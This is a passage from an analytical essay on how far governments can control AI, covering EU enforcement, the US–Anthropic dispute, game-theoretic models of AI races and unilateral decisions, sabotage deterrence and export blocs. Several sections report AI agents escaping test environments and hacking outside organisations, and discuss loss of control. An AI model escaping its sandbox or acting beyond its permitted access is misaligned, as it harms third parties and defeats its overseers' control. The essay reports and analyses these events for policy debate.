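When a clinic sends its scans to a model in another country, the clinic's government can still forbid the practice, inspect the clinic's records and fine its managers. It can also block the service, and it can fine the foreign company if that company has an office or assets in the clinic's country. But its inspectors cannot enter the data centre, and they may not notice if the developer changes the model. The government also has no say over how the developer trains the next version.

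The force of a government's threat to shut a company out of its market depends on how much that market is worth. A developer will go to some trouble to keep hundreds of millions of customers, but it can leave a country of two million while losing little revenue. A developer can also decide what is technically possible before any legislature gets involved. *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (Roberts, 2024) gives the example of contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities needed Apple and Google's cooperation to make these apps work well on phones, and the two companies released a system that prevented governments from collecting infection data in a central database. Britain and Germany, among others, eventually accepted the design, while France refused it and built its own app. The design protected people's privacy and may well have been better than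 what the governments wanted, but even with full legal power over public health, they had to accept it or do without the companies' system.

If a model's weights are open, the clinic can download it and run it on its own computer, and no foreign company can then switch it off, change it or see the scans. The computer is on the country's own territory, where inspectors can examine it. In this respect the government has more control than it had over the foreign company's service. But anyone else can download the same file, and the government has no provider it can order to block dangerous requests. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's concept of interdependence sovereignty, a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. Governments have this ability over chips, but hardly at all over a file that thousands of people already have.

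A government can still partly restrict a model's use after people have downloaded it. It can ban hospitals, banks and employers from using the model, and these organisations will mostly obey because they have licences and reputations to lose. It can require websites to remove the file, which makes it harder to find. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run at a useful speed, so the government can ask data centres who is running them. None of this would stop a careful criminal with a smaller model and an ordinary computer. Open weights make a country less dependent on foreign companies, but they also weaken its government's control over its own residents.

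### What the European Union can enforce

The European Union is a good test of how much control a government can have without leading developers of its own, because it has a large market, a detailed AI law and officials to enforce it. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to back its evaluations and market restrictions with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

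The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

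Until August, the European Commission could learn about some of the world's most capable AI models only if the companies were willing to show them. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. OpenAI offered access to a new model voluntarily. A Commission spokesman said that the Commission's new powers would ensure access to Mythos if it was needed, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the time.

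The first test of the new powers came in October, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions to developers of the most advanced models cover their security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Officials were still assessing the companies' answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes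 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These investigations may fail because of the AI Act's research exemption. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. But Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that their developers never release.

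If the exemption covers testing, the EU can control which finished models Europeans may buy, but not what developers do before a model is finished, which is when these agents escaped. If it doesn't, European officials can demand changes in laboratories on another continent, though the company will comply only if it values the European market enough.

A government can harm its own country by using even an undisputed legal power over AI. The EU has more control over foreign AI than almost any other government without leading developers, but its strongest sanction, barring a leading model from the market, would hurt the European firms and hospitals that rely on the model as well as the company. They might have no equally good European replacement. The EU could also face retaliation. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU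 with "substantial" tariffs.

### What the United States can enforce

The American government seems much better placed, since most of the compute and the companies that own it are within its jurisdiction. Its dispute with Anthropic tests how far this control goes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep a supplier's products out of defence work.

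Courts have since reached different conclusions about the government's measures. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In mid-November the September ruling still stood.

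The dispute can look like evidence of state control. A leading AI developer tried to limit what its own government could do with its product, and the government rejected the limits and penalised the company. Other developers now know they might be penalised for a similar demand. The state is still constitutionally supreme, as Roberts observes of states in general.

The opposite view is that the government's own argument implies its control is limited, because Anthropic could be a security risk only if it kept some control over its models that the Pentagon lacked. The designation let the military reject Claude but did not give it an unrestricted version. A government that wanted to go further might use the law to seize the model's weights, but it would then need people to run and improve them, and most of those people work for the companies.

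The August ruling constrained the executive, but the court that issued it is also part of the state, so the ruling is weaker evidence of the state's limits than it first appears. Freedom of speech is also one of the terms that Pettit expects citizens to impose on their government. If a government could punish any developer for its opinions, it would have more power over AI, but its people would have less control over the government. On balance, the case shows that the American state can decide what it buys and on what terms, but its control over how companies build models is much less certain.

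Governments have even less control over models that companies use only internally. The public learned of the summer's incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. China's security assessments apply to services offered to the public, so a model used only by a company's own engineers does not necessarily require one. A company could use such a model for months to write code or to design its successor. If a government learns of the model only when it goes on sale, it may be able to forbid the sale, but it cannot undo what the company has already done with the model.

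### What most states can and cannot decide

A state with neither leading developers nor much compute can still make decisions about AI that affect people's daily lives. It can decide whether judges, police officers and teachers may use AI, and for what. It can make a clinic liable for a wrong diagnosis, protect workers from automated dismissal, and refuse permission for a data centre that would strain its water supply. Officials can enforce these decisions against organisations that operate in the open.

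But such a state cannot decide what the next frontier models will be able to do, when they will appear, or what safety tests they must pass first. It cannot guarantee that a foreign company will keep supplying a model its hospitals depend on. It also cannot remove open weights from every computer on its territory. It therefore mostly controls the use of AI, and mainly use by people and organisations that do not hide what they do.

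In a narrow sense, this state may even meet the first condition for building frontier models, because nobody builds one on its territory. More than 150 governments could each have perfect control over frontier development at home without affecting a single frontier model. Even if every government met the condition, nearly all control over making frontier AI would therefore rest with the few that have developers to govern, above all the United States and China.

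Where governments fail to control AI, control usually passes to companies. Some humans are then still in control, unless the system escapes its developers too, but this is much further from giving everyone a say than government control is. Roberts distinguishes control from authority, which is control that the people affected have consented to, and finds that large technology companies have a great deal of control but only a weak claim to authority. Citizens can at least hope to vote out a government that handles AI badly, but a patient in a country without AI developers cannot vote out the board of the foreign company whose model reads their scan.

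## Harms that cross borders and races between states

A government that fully controls AI at home can still approve something that injures people abroad. The second of the five conditions is that no government's choices about AI do serious harm to people elsewhere who have not agreed to the risk. Whether this condition holds depends partly on what AI can do at a distance and partly on how governments behave when they know that other governments are also making decisions about AI.

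### How AI harm crosses borders

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and covers evidence published before December 2025. Cyberattacks are one of the better-documented ways AI can cause harm across borders. In an American government competition, one AI system found 77 per cent of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people. The attacker, the developer and the victim can be in three different countries, and if the attacker runs an open-weight model offline, there may be no government that notices the preparations. The same abilities help defenders find and repair weaknesses first,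 and it is uncertain which side gains more. But an attacker can try again after a failure, while a hospital needs to know that a defensive tool is reliable, and there is no standard way to check this.

AI could also cause harm across borders by helping someone make a biological weapon. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anyone using a model's advice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much protection these obstacles give. If they failed, a contagious virus would spread across borders regardless of which government had licensed the model.

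Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence up to late 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 showed that a model can affect outsiders before any regulator has approved its release.

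Harm through markets is harder to classify. By the end of 2025, AI had no visible effect on overall employment, but there were some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The bookkeepers who lost their foreign clients suffered a loss, but the clients gained a cheaper service, and sellers do not normally need their competitors' permission to offer one. If every such loss counted as a serious harm, any country could veto another's inventions. The case against the second condition is therefore stronger if it rests on attacks, disease and loss of control. But markets do spread these dangers. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, support healthcare and financial services across the world, so one fault can disrupt many countries at once. Firms can also respond to a strict law by moving to a country with looser rules, which relocates the danger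 without reducing it.

Governments can block some harms from abroad by patching hospital software or stockpiling vaccines, and these defences are part of national control. But they make people pay for protection against a decision they had no part in, and they work badly against a new pathogen.

### Twenty governments and a result nobody wanted

A simple model shows how sensible national decisions can add up to a bad outcome. Suppose the world has 20 equal states, and each can run an AI project worth 10 to its own people. Each project carries an expected harm of 100, spread evenly, so every state bears 5, including the one that runs the project. Each government compares 10 with 5 and approves.

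If all 20 states go ahead with their projects, each people gains 10 and bears 20 × 5 = 100 in harm, a net loss of 90. Every government obeys its people and enforces its laws, and none dominates another. Yet no people gets what it wants, since all would be better off with no projects.

A government that foresees this still has no reason to hold back alone, because it would give up 10 and save its people only 5, leaving them at −95. With *n* equal states and a harm of *H*, a government approves any project worth more than *H*/*n* to its people, but the world gains only if the project is worth more than *H*. In this example, governments approve projects worth between 5 and 100 even though these leave the world worse off. With 200 equal states, that range would start at 0.5. Larger states are more careful because they bear more of the harm. A country that bore a fifth of it would lose 20 to gain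 10 and would refuse, although the largest countries may also expect larger benefits.

Partial agreements can help. If three of the 20 states agree to stop, each gives up 10 and avoids 15, so each ends at −85. But the other 17 avoid the same 15 and give up nothing, which leaves them at −75. If one member breaks the agreement while the other two keep it, its outcome improves from −85 to −80. Even an agreement that benefits all its members therefore needs some means of enforcement.

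The numbers are invented, and they leave out benefits that cross borders. If a project produces a vaccine that everyone can use, the sponsoring government may count too little of the benefit, so 20 separate governments may run too few such projects. The example applies where the harm to foreigners exceeds the benefit to them, which is plausible for an AI system that helps people attack hospitals and much less plausible for one that reads medical scans.

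### Whether governments could count outsiders

The governments in the model ignore harm to foreigners. Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, traces a similar bias in real democracies to their institutions. Because only voters at home can punish a government for neglecting them, neglecting people abroad loses no votes and may even win some. Treaties usually need approval from domestic legislators who depend on local constituencies, which limits what even an enlightened leader can concede. Elections also favour the present over future generations. Álvarez would add a chamber to international institutions that represents people regardless of nationality, or require majorities of both states and population. If democracies refuse to reform, Álvarez thinks citizens may justifiably redirect their share of taxes to the international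 bodies that pursue agreed global goals.

Christiano accepts that the bias exists but doubts that it is inherent in democracy, because it would then vary less between democracies than it does. Some give well above the agreed 0.7 per cent of national income in development aid, but most give less, and countries with stronger welfare states tend to give more. Christiano also suspects that citizens care about distant compatriots partly because they have to deal with them when making laws, so fairer negotiations between rich and poor countries might produce similar concern across borders.

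In the 20-state model, a little concern for foreigners would be enough to make a government refuse a project. If the government gives harm to foreigners a weight *w*, where 1 means that it counts the same as harm to its own citizens, it weighs a benefit of 10 against a harm of 5 + 95*w* and refuses once *w* exceeds about 0.05. But if the benefit were 60, *w* would have to exceed about 0.58. Christiano's hope is therefore realistic for projects of modest value but much less so for very profitable ones, and governments expect frontier AI to be very profitable.

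Christiano's remedy for governments that remain selfish is to allow other states to pressure or even coerce those that refuse to cooperate on unscrupulous or irrational grounds, for example because they reject what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists believe about climate change. This remedy would seldom apply to AI at present. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of whom see at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is alarming, but it is not a consensus, so a state that stayed out of an AI agreement could usually claim to disagree in good faith.

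### Small risks and the least cautious state

Governments that cared equally about everyone would still not be safe deciding separately. Suppose that each of 20 states accepts a 1 per cent chance per year that its AI projects cause a worldwide catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent, and over ten years it is about 87 per cent. Nobody chose either figure. Each government might reasonably think that a cure for cancer justifies a 1 per cent risk. But if all 20 are pursuing the same cure, the world runs the risk 20 times to get the cure once.

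Governments can also make mistakes about what is safe. When several regulators each have a small chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, they are in what *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls a unilateralist situation, in which any one agent can act for all. If five states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous release as safe, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

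In the model, every agent wants the common good. Each estimates an action's value as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the highest estimate is positive, and that estimate tends to be further above the true value when there are more agents. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, four agents give about an even chance that someone acts. In one example, 20 countries can each cool the Earth by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, the twentieth goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. A historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not.

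Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in such situations should often defer to existing laws, but note that national laws only move the problem to the level of countries, because the country that judges the action most favourably will probably allow it. This is a serious difficulty for the view that national controls add up to humanity's control, since a licensing law that stops the most reckless company in one country cannot stop the most reckless country.

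#### When judgments are correlated

The figure of 41 per cent assumes that the five governments err independently. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful release falls to 10 per cent. If they share a judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 25 per cent. Correlation therefore reduces the danger from the least cautious state, but it also makes a majority vote less effective as a remedy. Five independent governments voting by majority would wrongly approve the release less than 1 per cent of the time, while five that relied on the same test would do so 10 per cent of the time.

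Accidents can also be correlated. If a single hidden flaw would make either all 20 projects fail in the same year or none, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1 per cent instead of 18, but any catastrophe would involve all 20. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models process information in similar ways, which makes some correlation likely.

#### Whether rational governments escape the curse

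*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the curse depends on agents who act naively on their own impressions. A government's approval makes a difference only if every other government has refused, so a rational government would ask what it should believe in that case and conclude that it had probably missed something. But if every government always refused for this reason, their refusals would provide no evidence about the danger, and each would again have reason to trust its own impression. The solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time.

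In the essay's example, 15 agents each form an impression of whether an action is harmful, and each impression has a 75 per cent chance of being right. An agent with a favourable impression should go ahead with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the essay's formulas, this caution lowers the chance that someone takes a harmful action to about 43 per cent, from 99 per cent if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote would help far more, since it would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

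Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people are capable of this kind of reasoning, although they cite a study in which firms bidding in federal auctions handled a similar problem well. Reasoning this way is harder still between states. A government that does so treats other governments' refusals as evidence of danger, which makes sense only if they want the same thing, and a rival's refusal may merely reflect its own interests.

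Joint decisions are subject to a version of the unilateralist's curse if every state has a veto. If a good treaty needs all five states, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as bad, the treaty fails 41 per cent of the time. A majority vote avoids this, but someone has to decide who votes. A vote among only the states able to act would leave out millions of people who would bear the consequences. Perhaps a state that intends to ignore the result should not have a vote.

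The main objection to deferring to a group is that much progress has come from people who did not defer. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failures like Austin's, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. Either way, such examples do not justify every irreversible release of a dangerous model.

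### Races

In a race, a rival's progress also changes how much risk a government is willing to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model in which *n* teams, which could be states, compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

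Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. No team can gain by changing its safety level when these effects balance, that is, when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is whatever remains. With μ at 1, the results are:

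| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The risk falls as cutting corners gains a team less compared with skill and resources (a higher μ). In most versions of the model, adding teams increases the danger. This complicates national strategies of AI sovereignty, because a country that builds its own frontier developer gains control over it but also adds a competitor.

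Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capabilities, and is also 67 per cent if both teams know each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. Inspections between rivals could therefore make a race worse, unless they also help the rivals agree to slow down, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend considering.

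### When pausing serves a state's interest

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption because a disaster could mean human extinction. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

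Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest where both have a good idea of what success requires. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by racing if *C* is below about 1.6 and by pausing if *C* is above about 8.9. In between, each does better by doing what its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then a less reliable way to win. If one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other sees racing as its only chance.

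This result answers the claim that rational states *must* race. A government that took extinction seriously could easily put *C* far above 9. But the result depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and they may care more about the next election than the country's long-term interest. The model also treats the contest as a single choice between two players, with no option between a full pause and a race. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

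*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence of how people behave in a race. The experiment paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

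The researchers had predicted that people facing a maximum of 90 per cent would be more careful than those facing 60, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponents' behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers need to test them again. The participants were also individuals whose setbacks hurt only themselves, whereas a state in an AI race endangers others too. If governments behave similarly, stricter warnings about risk will do less to slow a race than visible restraint by a rival.

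### Whether racing makes a country safer

Supporters of racing argue that losing would be worse than the risks of going fast. In October 2025, public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. On this view, a people can lose control of its future by being too careful, because a rival with far better AI could dictate terms to it.

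Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts national security as the goal and argues that abandoning safety rules fails to achieve it. Leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Good rules need not slow companies down, and they can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. A country without rules is also more exposed to harm from its own technology. If it stops requiring firms to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, it makes a biological attack on its own people easier.

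The argument about screening is the strongest of these, because it holds no matter who wins the race. The argument about leads is weaker. Countries with similar test scores can have vastly different amounts of computing power, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the leader's AI speeds up its research. Rapid diffusion also weakens the case for acting alone. If rivals can copy a dangerous capability within months, a country that refuses to develop it gains only those months of safety. Abiri therefore makes a good case for safeguards that protect the country adopting them, but a weaker one for unilateral restraint at the frontier.

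#### Deterring one another's projects

A different proposal is that states should use force to stop each other from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state's bid for AI dominance threatens its rivals, because success would put them at that state's mercy and losing control of the AI would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by means ranging from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare to try. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI states. To keep it stable, they recommend announcing in advance how responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and making them more transparent.

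Deterrence, if it worked, would let some states block the most dangerous projects abroad. But a threat of sabotage deters only if rivals can see a project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Training runs are harder to identify than missile launches, because a run for a dangerous system can look much like one for a commercial product. A state that fears it will detect a project too late has reason to strike early. The unilateralist's curse also applies. If five states could each sabotage a harmless project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance, the chance of an unjustified attack is again 41 per cent.

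Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rivals' projects among the problems that have no neat technical solution. Even a stable system would leave out most of the world, because few states could credibly threaten a data centre in the United States or China. It would also do nothing about lesser harms, such as the release of a model that helps criminals, since no state would risk a war over that. Sabotage lies outside Pettit's sovereign liberties too, since it would attack a project that had not yet harmed anyone.

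### Whether a race can dominate a state

Suppose a government wants to require a year of safety tests for new frontier models, and its people agree. It drops the plan because a rival would use the year to get ahead. The rival made no threat and may not even know about the plan. In Pettit's theory, only agents can dominate, so competition as such does not make a people unfree. The minister who dropped the plan neither begged nor took orders, and so passes the straight-talk test, but the people still do not get the policy they wanted.

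Structural critics of Pettit think this definition of domination is too narrow, because it requires an identifiable agent who imposes the evil intentionally or negligently. They also object that Pettit treats peoples as more separate, and states as more self-sufficient, than they are. In the 20-state model, each people's situation results from what all the others do, and no people can change its own situation alone. Whether one powerful state or nineteen ordinary ones caused the situation may make little difference to the people living in it.

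Pettit's restriction is needed because if anything that narrows a people's options dominates them, then droughts and falling prices do too, and the idea no longer identifies what is wrong with having a master. Unlike a drought, a master can be made to answer for how they use their power. But an AI race is also different from a drought, because it consists entirely of decisions that people could make differently if they coordinated. The critics are right that this makes it a political problem, even if "domination" is the wrong word for it.

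Many races also involve domination in Pettit's own sense, in which an agent has uncontrolled power to interfere with others. States race largely because they fear that a victorious rival with overwhelming AI would have this power over them. In a race between two states, each fears the other. The problem is purely structural when there are many competitors, each government relaxes its rules a little to keep companies from leaving, and none has power over the rest.

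The disagreement affects who is responsible. If one state dominates another, the dominated state has a complaint against it. If a structure traps all the states, they share the duty to change it, and none can fulfil that duty alone. In both cases humanity has less control of AI, because the people of a racing state cannot safely slow its AI development unless their rivals slow down too.

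## Decisions in leading AI states that bind everyone else

The third of the five conditions is that no state is under another's power. Governments and companies in the United States and China, the two leading AI states, decide how fast to build AI, what to publish, who may buy the products, and which rules and values are built into them. Washington and Beijing seldom give other governments direct orders about AI, but other countries have to live with the results of these decisions, and some results are much easier to escape than others.

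### How fast to build

In July 2025 President Trump said that the United States would win the AI race. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for fewer regulatory obstacles and faster permits for data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that winning also means making American-led systems "the global default".

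This policy affects when a hospital in Peru can get better diagnostic software, and when criminals can get better tools for attacking that hospital. Peru's voters had no part in it. But one government's decision has limited effect. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would carry on, so the frontier would still advance, but more slowly. A few other countries could also slow it, because the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. Most countries supply nothing comparable that they could withhold.

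### What to publish and what to keep secret

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting results in lattice cryptography that one of its unreleased Claude models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The security of lattice systems depends on problems such as finding the shortest step from one point of the grid to another, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general. The American standards agency, NIST, based two of its main standards for resisting quantum computers on such problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Organisations in many countries are adopting both.

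Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on lattices with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time. Suppose that one attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and another takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. When *n* is 1,024, the first needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the second, which is quasi-polynomial, needs 2¹⁰⁰. That is a vast improvement, although 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still hopelessly many. (These formulas illustrate the term and are not the costs of Anthropic's attack.)

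Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack breaks neither standard but expects it to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The experts in Dille and DiMolfetta's *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (2026) nevertheless saw a reason to adopt quantum-resistant systems sooner.

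No foreign government could have stopped this research or ordered Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic published it with machine-checked proofs that cryptographers anywhere can verify, so the decision served outsiders well. But the decision was the company's, and it concerned systems that nearly every country will rely on.

Another set of findings led to a different decision. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half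 of 2027 instead of several years from now, and American officials have urged everyone else to hurry too. Other countries therefore have to speed up an expensive migration because of discoveries whose details remain unpublished.

Researchers who find a serious flaw normally report it privately, because publishing it at once would help attackers. That is a good reason for the secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the American government in particular should advise on what the world learns. The National Security Agency, which has told organisations how to respond, also spies on foreign communications. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discoveries exist, so at least one ally knows something about them. A government without that knowledge has to trust that nobody will use the weaknesses against it before it has replaced its systems.

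### Who may buy chips and models

Export controls turn such decisions into law. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. It has also planned limits for countries that are not its rivals. A rule the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have exempted 18 close allies and capped how many advanced chips most other countries could buy. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) names India, Singapore and Malaysia among the countries facing caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The withdrawal was good news for all three, but they still depend on American decisions, because a later administration could bring the caps back.

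Some controls also apply far outside the country that makes them. Under the American foreign direct product rule, a chip factory in Asia may need an American licence to sell chips to certain customers if it made them with American technology. China copied the idea in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

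Companies also restrict sales. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to firms that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. The European Commission spent months asking for access to Mythos, which is a milder example because the Commission, unlike most governments, represents a large market.

### What comes with the product

Countries that import a model also import the choices other people made in training it. China's interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. American rules can spread the same way. A July 2025 executive order requires models that federal agencies buy to meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality, and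 a company may find it cheaper to sell the same version to everyone.

An importing country can resist this more easily than the other decisions. If the weights are open, a local company can retrain the model to answer questions about religion or history differently, and the government can test it before schools use it. But retraining takes money and skilled people. A bias that nobody has noticed is also hard to correct, especially in a language few of the model's makers speak.

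### The two blocs

Each of the two leading AI states now invites other countries to join a group. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, had joined by August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Under the non-binding arrangement, members can share in investment projects, and the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls. Helberg told Congress that the defining question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do" (quoted in New India Abroad).

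On 15 November ten members, including India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco. It proposed five working groups but left open how the members would carry out their commitments. The American government also plans to fund a customs platform, starting in Panama, that would use AI to assess cargo and speed up shipments from trusted companies. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the platform could influence whose goods move quickly, and raises the question of how an excluded company could correct an error.

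China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), they included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Within a month it had 38 members. Its guiding idea is "digital sovereignty", which a Chinese position paper presented at the United Nations in July describes as every country's right to choose its own path of technological development. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 Chinese initiative that asked states to respect one another's sovereignty when supplying AI abroad.

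That principle is very close to the view that national controls are enough. It would protect a small country from a supplier that tried to dictate its laws, but also China from outsiders' objections to how it builds AI, including objections from people whom Chinese models might harm.

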